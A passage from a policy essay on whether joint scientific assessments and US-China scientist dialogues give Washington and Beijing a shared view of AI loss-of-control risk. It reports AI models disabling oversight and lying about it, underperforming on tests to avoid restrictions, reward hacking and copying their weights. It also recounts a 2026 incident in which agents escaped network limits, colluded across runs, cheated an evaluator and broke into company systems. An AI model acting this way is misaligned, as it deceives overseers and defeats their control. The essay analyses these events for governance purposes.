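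Other scholars think surviving a crisis can make people overconfident. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces and found that secrecy and fear of blame often kept organisations from learning from them. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argued that people who overlook the part luck played in past crises become too sure that they can manage the next one. Psychological experiments support this worry. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people who knew of a near miss were more willing to take a risk, apparently because they counted the near miss as a success.

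The two American officials who commented on Perroots's memorandum wrote that he believed he had made "a correct judgment but for the wrong reasons". If his superiors had remembered only that the alert passed peacefully, they might have credited their procedures for an outcome that was partly luck. In the cases above, governments learned more about how to talk to each other in an emergency than about how likely one was to kill them. So Nye and his critics may both be right, but about different things.

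The evidence is also biased, because historians can study only the crises that people survived. If ten crises each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would be about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk were 25% per crisis, there would still be a 6% chance. And if a nuclear war would have left no historians, any historian who looked back would find ten cases of leaders who stepped back in time, whatever the risk had been.

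Gaps in the historical record affect the argument about learning as well as estimates of risk. The clearest proof that leaders fail to learn would be a crisis in which misreading each other led them into nuclear war, and there is no such case to study. Secrecy hides other cases. Miles points out that so few close calls are known that reinterpreting one can change the overall picture.

### When a crisis creates common knowledge

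These cases suggest that a crisis makes a danger common knowledge when it threatens both sides, both see the threat, and neither can put all the blame on the other. With so few cases, these conditions are only a reasoned guess.

If a disaster threatens only one country, its rival can blame it on that country's carelessness. A Western government could conclude from Chernobyl that Soviet reactors were dangerous without changing its view of its own. Similarly, if two states each think only the other's AI project is badly run, they can agree that racing is dangerous and still race.

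Both sides also have to see the danger and know that the other has seen it. Kennedy and Khrushchev read each other's letters and watched each other back down. Petrov's alarm was as relevant to Washington as to Moscow, but only Moscow knew about it. If a company or government hid an AI incident from the rival power, that power would likewise be unaware of a danger relevant to both.

The condition about blame is the hardest to meet, because each government usually gains by accusing the other. A government that blames a danger only on its rival sees a reason to defeat or restrain that rival, not a reason for both sides to hold back. Khrushchev and Kennedy accused each other, but Khrushchev also wrote that both were pulling on the rope, and Kennedy admitted an American pilot's mistake.

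Even when a crisis meets all three conditions, the knowledge may last only as long as the people who went through it stay in power. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in October 1964. Their successors inherited the hotline and the test ban, but most Americans learned a version of the crisis that left out the missiles in Turkey.

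## Do joint scientific assessments give governments a shared view of AI risk?

Governments can also learn about a danger before it causes a crisis by asking scientists to assess it. A joint assessment is one that several governments request together. Scientific unions, not governments, requested SCOPE's study of nuclear winter, so it was not a joint assessment. There are now two joint assessments of AI, the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of a United Nations panel. If Washington and Beijing both treated one of them as authoritative, each would know roughly what the other had been told about loss of control.

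### From Bletchley to the 2026 report

The mandate for the *International AI Safety Report* dates from November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Xu (2026) says the signatories recognised shared concerns about potentially catastrophic risks and promised to cooperate on research and risk assessment. The declaration said that the most capable AI systems, those at the "frontier", pose particular risks. Bengio and colleagues list "issues of control" among these risks.

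The declaration had strengths as a way of creating common knowledge, because both governments signed the same text at the same event and each saw the other do it. But signing required no sacrifice, so a government that didn't fear losing control could sign as easily as one that did, and the phrase "issues of control" is vague enough to cover almost anything. It was also Joe Biden's administration that signed for the United States, and Donald Trump returned to office 14 months later.

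The governments at Bletchley asked for a report because they lacked a common factual basis. At the seminar Xu covered, Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, said governments had faced many questions about AI without much consensus on "the actual technical realities". The first edition appeared in January 2025 and, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), drew on 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The US Department of Commerce was named among its supporters, but the writers did most of the work while Biden was president, so that support is weak evidence of what Trump's officials thought.

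Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. In Paris, the United States refused to sign a declaration calling for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Vice President JD Vance claimed that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*).

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing a shorter "Key Update" between editions of the International AI Safety Report because a yearly schedule was too slow. A second update, in November 2025, found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

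### How the writers produced the 2026 edition

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the government's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the project (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for its text. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed to it. It covers evidence published before December 2025.

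Outside specialists commented on the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The panellists gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to use. Bengio and colleagues say in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work.

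This arrangement let the writers be frank, since no government could strike out a sentence it disliked. But it also means a government's participation reveals little about its beliefs. China's nomination shows that an office in Beijing chose an expert, and that the expert could read and criticise a draft. Whoever made the choice may not have read the chapter on loss of control.

China and the United States also took part in different ways. China's government backed the report, but no Chinese company is on the list of reviewers. The US government did not endorse it, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all sent reviewers. Academics from both countries served as senior advisers, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

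### The missing American endorsement

In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but had declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, and no official reason is publicly known.

American officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have wanted no part in any international report. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same administration had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and in January 2026 the United States had left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Later in February, it voted against the membership of the UN's AI panel.

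Why the United States did not endorse the report matters to Beijing. If Washington stays out of joint reports on principle, its absence is not evidence that it is unconcerned about losing control of AI, and Chinese analysts would have to look elsewhere for signs of concern. If it rejected the findings, they should expect it to race to develop AI. Without an explanation, they have to allow for both. Anyone in Beijing who took American support for the 2025 edition as a sign of shared concern also now has less reason to believe the concern is shared. The missing endorsement may therefore have done more damage than never backing the report would have.

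China's support for the report is also uncertain evidence that it worries about losing control of AI, because a government that wants to be seen as a responsible power has reason to back such a report whatever it thinks of the danger. Xu's article for China Daily mentioned China's part in the report, the country's 24.2% share of the world's notable AI models in 2024, and the safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. It stressed the need for international coordination, a long-standing theme of Chinese diplomacy, but did not mention loss of control.

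### What line-by-line approval would add

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, requires much more of governments. Scientists write its long reports, but delegates from member governments approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates decide by consensus, and the scientists attend to make sure every sentence still matches the underlying chapters. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued over whether the human influence on the climate was "appreciable" and settled on "discernible". In 2021, delegates approved a statement that it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

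When a delegation approves a sentence in a joint assessment, it sees all the others approve it too. This goes further than a public announcement, because every delegation also has to say that it agrees. A government can still ignore the finding later, but it can hardly claim that it never heard it, because its rivals can quote the exact words it accepted, in an agreed translation.

IPCC assessments appear every five to eight years, which would be far too slow for AI. Since every government has to consent to the summaries, a few can weaken a sentence or remove it. In 2014 delegates cut graphs of emissions by countries' income level from one summary because the graphs had implications for who should pay. The scientists' full chapters kept the material, but far fewer officials read those.

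A government can approve an assessment without believing its findings. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States said its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

A government's approval of a joint statement about AI risk is stronger evidence that it is worried if an unworried government would be unlikely to approve. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing fears losing control of AI, and both are considering a joint sentence about the danger. If a worried government would approve the sentence 90% of the time and an unworried one 60% of the time, Beijing's approval would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is worried to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. That is slightly below the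 confidence in a rival's restraint that a state needed in the payoff example, which was about 64% when the risk of disaster was 0.3. But if the sentence had consequences that an unworried government would dislike, such as a duty to let inspectors in, such a government might approve it only 30% of the time. Beijing's approval would then raise Washington's confidence to 75%.

Line-by-line approval also fails if the United States or China, the two governments that matter most, will not attend. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, which uses this procedure. A possible compromise for AI would be for scientists to decide what the long report says and for governments to approve only a single page on loss of control. Approval would then take days instead of years, and a government that refused would at least have to say which sentence it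 objected to.

### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control: planning for the long term, evading monitoring, copying itself, deceiving people, inferring what they believe and intend, persuading them to do things, and recognising its own situation, such as whether it is being tested. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or how strong each capability would have to be.

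Most of the evidence came from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it when the researchers confronted them. In another, an AI playing a game failed to answer a fellow player, then claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

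That last result weakens the rest of the evidence, because a model that can detect when it is being tested may conceal the abilities the test is meant to find. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test and considered sabotaging its performance so that OpenAI would deploy it. Models had also become better at reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until a model was in use.

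Other capabilities were weaker. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, but on longer tasks they lost track of their progress and could not handle unexpected obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server. Outside the laboratory, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Loss of control would probably require a system to combine several of these capabilities over a long period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this, and concluded that those systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

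The assessment does not try to settle how likely a future loss of control is, and describes a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". Some experts think that even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The assessment attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it.

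Such an assessment gives two governments common terms, a common list of warning signs and a common set of experiments to argue about, all of which Lewis's account of common knowledge requires, but it does not give them an estimate of the risk. In the payoff example, states race if they put the risk of disaster at 0.1 and may hold back if they put it at 0.3. Officials in Washington and Beijing could read the same chapter carefully and come away with either number, and neither side could work out the other's number from the text.

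### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

A UN General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 set up a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states that the panel's work is supposed to inform. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. They publish yearly reports and shorter thematic briefs, and no UN body has to approve their findings. But their mandate excludes military AI, where each of the two governments probably has most to fear from the other.

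The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported a result of 117 to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate".

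A recorded vote is a very good way to create common knowledge, and this one made it common knowledge that the United States opposed the panel. It showed much less about how governments saw the risk from AI. Lovelace's complaint was about the UN's authority, and a government could make it while being terrified of losing control of AI. China's vote was equally uninformative, since China gave up nothing by supporting a panel of scientists.

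| Assessment | Who chooses the experts | Who settles the text | How often | Recent American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments nominate the advisory panel | The chair and writers | Yearly, with interim updates | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The 40 members | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Voted against the appointments |
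| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the panel's scientific leadership selects them | Governments approve the summary line by line | Every five to eight years | Announced its withdrawal in January 2026 |

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and presented it at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, summarises the panel's findings in seven areas, from economics to human rights. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that it may be too late to act on a risk once the evidence for it is clear. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria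 Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 member states in Geneva. A forum in which every country has a voice may be fairer, but the danger of a race depends almost entirely on the United States and China.

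The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many of the governments attending were evidently more interested in getting a share of the technology than in a scientific report on its dangers.

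At a Brookings discussion two weeks later, several participants still thought the dialogue had gone reasonably well, partly because the panel's report had widened the UN's agenda to include safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's term runs for almost two years after that. Meanwhile, China was building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By late July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it, but Tanner and colleagues report that none was Western. If each power relies on a forum that the other avoids, the two governments can't see the same evidence at the same time through either forum.

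### How well has the February judgement aged?

The evidence for the 2026 edition stopped at the end of November 2025. If the length of tasks that agents could handle doubled every seven months, it would have doubled by the beginning of July 2026, and if it doubled every four months, it would have more than tripled by then. The statement that agents fail on long tasks was therefore likely to become outdated quickly, however good the science was.

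On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief summarizes how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access. The agents exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

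In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had now coincided "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The February report gave essentially the same three conditions, and it said that models which showed such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

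But people stopped the agents from escaping for good, so whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The February report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and the incident falls short of that. The UN panel's definition requires only that people be unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own, and the incident comes much closer to that. The same scientist led both bodies, yet within eight months they had published different thresholds for the same term, so officials could quote whichever one supports their view of the incident.

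The February judgement was probably right about the systems it covered. Its claim that the evidence came from laboratories no longer holds, and governments that still rely on it have an outdated picture. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when it might occur.

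Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model's alignment. In their view, this turns corporate misconduct into a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability, which has a long record of working. They also ask why the panel chose this case and criticise it as opaque. The panel had acknowledged part of this criticism by calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but it described the way training can give agents goals of their own as the graver concern.

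The two explanations are compatible, because a careless company can also have a misaligned model, but they lead to different fears. An official who accepts only the critics' account will conclude that OpenAI needs better security and a larger fine. That conclusion gives a government no reason to slow down in a race, or to worry about its own developers if it thinks they are more careful.

The two assessments avoid policy recommendations so that governments of every persuasion can trust them, but Bengio, their best-known scientist, has been campaigning in public at the same time. On 9 September he wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) that recent incidents were a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He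 may well be right, and few people know the evidence better, but his campaigning could give governments an excuse to discount the assessments, just as Velikhov's campaign against missile defence gave American officials an excuse to discount what he told them about nuclear winter. The overlap between the two assessments also means that the UN panel's conclusions are not a fully independent check on those of the *International AI Safety Report*.

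### Signs of use in Beijing and Washington

Joint scientific assessments clearly give both governments a source of evidence they can read, which is the first step toward that evidence influencing their conduct. It is harder to show that either government has accepted the evidence.

The best sign of a shared view from China comes from the Brookings discussion. Participants said that the three risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and that officials are building systems to track risks in those categories. The discussion was anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who said this or which laws they meant. The report also places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside everyday failures such as fabricated information and faulty code, so lawmakers could adopt the category with only the everyday failures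 in mind.

China's own AI Safety Governance Framework is more direct. Its 2025 version made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. The authorities released a third version with a revised classification of risks on 14 September 2026, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. These guidelines suggest that at least the offices that write them take the danger seriously. They do not show that the offices learned of it from a joint assessment, since Chinese scientists could have persuaded them without one. The participants at Brookings disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AI that matches humans in all areas.

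In the United States, the clearest use of the *International AI Safety Report* is by a state. According to Tanner and colleagues, California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to report certain incidents, draws partly on it. Through this law, the report affects what developers must do, which is important because many of the leading American developers are based in California. But California does not decide whether the United States races its rivals to develop AI.

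The federal government did act on frontier AI in 2026, though no evidence links its action to either assessment. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying which models it covers. A Chinese analyst might conclude that the administration worries about what its companies are building, or that it wants early use of their best models.

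The fourth link requires each government to see that the other has accepted the evidence. Chinese state media did at least report the UN panel's warning. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) appeared on the day of the brief and quoted the panel's concern that agents could adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. But the article came from Xinhua's English service, which writes for foreigners, and it attributed every claim to the panel. An American reader could learn from it that Beijing was willing to publicise the danger, particularly when the companies involved were American.

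Two days later, on 23 September 2026, both governments heard the warning together at a UN Security Council meeting that France had called on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that the race was one "where everyone loses" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI.

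The two powers replied with statements about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Xinhua's account of the meeting for Chinese readers, reports that he also said the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause. It reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. In this account, Russia's deputy ambassador was the one who put human control of AI first, and he wanted each state to decide for itself what that required. At the Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China had warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", which was closer to the fear Bengio described.

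Kratsios works in the White House and could take the warning directly to the president, whereas Fu would have had to send it to Beijing. Each delegation knew that the other had heard Bengio, but could tell little from the other's reply about whether that government believed him.

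## Have joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists reached their governments?

Scientists also issue joint warnings that no government has asked for. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all later worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Three more followed, in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The dialogues are unofficial, meaning that participants do not speak for their governments.

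IDAIS describes much the same procedure for each meeting. Participants discuss the risks and possible remedies, then turn the discussion into a consensus statement in English and Chinese. At all but the first meeting, they also presented the statement to officials or other policymakers. IDAIS does not explain who drafts the text or how participants settle objections, so outsiders can't tell which sentences were hard to agree on.

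The number of signers grew from 19 in 2023 to 32 in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, signed the last three statements. Chinese signers have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the last two, but no serving American official has signed any of the statements.

### From Ditchley to Shanghai

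The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and issued its statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The statement called for coordinated global action to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. That phrase could equally describe an AI system that escapes its operators or companies that build AI without regulation.

In March 2024 the Beijing meeting was more exact. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly as AI approached or surpassed human intelligence. It proposed that no AI system should:

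- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The lines on copying, power and deception describe steps towards losing control. They would be more useful to two governments than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control", but the meaning of some depends on a single adverb. American and Chinese officials could watch the same system acquire computing power and disagree about whether it had done so "unduly".

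The scientists asked states to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let companies sell abroad only if an international audit found that their home country's rules met a global standard. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Six months later in Venice, the participants described AI safety as a global public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. It asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from competition over AI capabilities. It proposed that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities write a global contingency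 plan together. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system was safe.

Futurism found the Venice text relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That criticism is fair, although the text refers readers to the Beijing red lines. For two rival states, its most useful request was probably for research into verification, including methods that might one day let one state check another's safety claims.

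The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was the first to present loss of control as a problem with existing systems. Its signers wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability and propensity are two of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. That report later judged that AI could not yet escape control. The two positions are compatible, because a system can undermine an effort to control it without defeating the effort. The signers called for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems that are safe by design. Earlier that year, one signer, Dan Hendrycks, had proposed deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, so scientists could evidently sign the call for cooperation without expecting cooperation to be enough.

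IDAIS planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but no statement from it is publicly known. In July 2026, scientists published a related text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which devotes a section to assessing the risk of losing control. The institute's director, Kwok-Yan Lam, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The text is a research agenda, so its requests of governments are more modest than those in the IDAIS statements.

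### A glossary and a visit

Experts from the Brookings Institution and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, have been discussing military AI since October 2019. They had held 11 rounds of talks by January 2025, when several of them described the dialogue in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, a co-founder of the dialogue, said the founders had feared an arms race between two countries that barely trusted or talked to each other. They began with only two countries because, in his view, the norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had also started between the superpowers.

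The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group in 2023, recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks, but the question of what exactly those risks were kept coming up. An American can learn from a glossary what a Chinese colleague means by a word, but not how likely the colleague thinks the danger is.

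The experts also agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions, a principle that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, thought the talks had built understanding and trust among the experts. She said that tension between the two countries had limited the talks' progress, and that declining trust had made it less certain that confidence-building measures could be established.

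The three Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 chose to focus solely on loss of control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to oversee systems too complex for people to supervise alone, such as monitoring them with other AI systems. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, presented a method that adapts intelligence agencies' practice of watching for early signs of an attack. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and industry representatives.

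Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They published the American case in some detail but did not report what any Chinese official said in response. Readers in Washington therefore learned that Chinese officials had heard the argument, but little about whether any of them had accepted it.

### How experts are supposed to change policy

The Pugwash conferences, which began bringing Soviet and Western scientists together in 1957, are the usual model for such talks. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with them. The hope is that experts can agree on a danger when their governments cannot, and then persuade officials in their own countries.

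Political scientists call a group of experts who share a body of knowledge and standards for judging it an epistemic community. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that one such community, of American strategists, developed the idea of nuclear arms control, and that the idea spread to the Soviet Union partly through contacts between scientists. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the influence of Soviet and Western scientists and doctors who worked together against the arms race. The centralised Soviet system gave them few ways to reach a decision-maker, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. In the United States, experts could approach more officials, but each had less power to change policy. If China resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, one briefing for the Politburo may influence policy more than years of conferences.

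Missile defence shows why it is hard to tell whether scientists' arguments changed a government's policy. In 1964 American scientists told a Pugwash meeting in India that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet scientists may have changed minds in Moscow by then. But the defences were also expensive and unreliable, and the United States had started to build its own, which gave Moscow another reason to negotiate. Leaders may also promote experts who already agree with them, in which case the experts' success is a result of the policy.

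### Loss of control in Chinese documents

Chinese officials were talking about losing control of AI before IDAIS existed, so the dialogues did not create their concern, though they may have strengthened it. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his remarks in a list of Chinese statements.

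The day after the scientists agreed on the Beijing red lines, they presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The scientists met officials again in Shanghai. Hinton also discussed AI safety with officials in private, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose founder signed the Shanghai statement.

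A Chinese standards body published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. The second followed in September 2025, two months after the Shanghai meeting. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that an appendix to the second version put human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The state-run China Daily reported that the framework warned of self-aware AI that might try to break free of human control.

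Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for domestic readers. China's internet regulator released it during a national cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where it would have had a foreign audience. This makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a diplomatic speech, because its writers had less to gain by impressing foreigners. But the framework isn't binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its dangers.

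The dialogues' clearest route to the Chinese state is through their participants. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have signed IDAIS statements, and MIRI lists all three among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the 2025 dialogue, requires tests for extreme risks before it releases a model, according to GCSP. Such testing takes time and money, so it is better evidence of concern than a signature.

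On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is always under human control (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had discussed the risk in relation to future technologies in general.

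Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to extend human control to preserving human judgement and power. That is closer to passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI too much, than to a system that resists its operators. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu thought Xi's emphasis on safety was a real shift, but left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. China's models were catching up with America's, and a country that wants to lead on AI benefits from appearing to share foreign concerns about it.

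In the same part of his speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. The passage was probably both a warning about runaway AI and an argument against export controls, and an American official could read it as either.

### American documents

Signs of influence are harder to find in Washington. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for research into how to interpret and control AI systems. The reason it gave was that unpredictable systems would be hard to use in defence, a much milder concern than that they might escape human control. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt largely with cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland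 Security roles in its arrangements for frontier models.

State law goes further in California, where SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, including those that involve loss of control, according to GCSP. The Venice statement had asked for incident reporting, but it may not have influenced the law, because California's legislators also had plenty of domestic advice.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 government and company documents, about two thirds of them Chinese, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled each relevant passage by risk or policy, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Two researchers graded each case separately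 and settled disagreements by discussion. The team left out international declarations to capture what each country told its own people.

They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The shared concerns they highlighted included the transparency and reliability of AI systems. Two governments could share those concerns without either fearing that AI might escape control.

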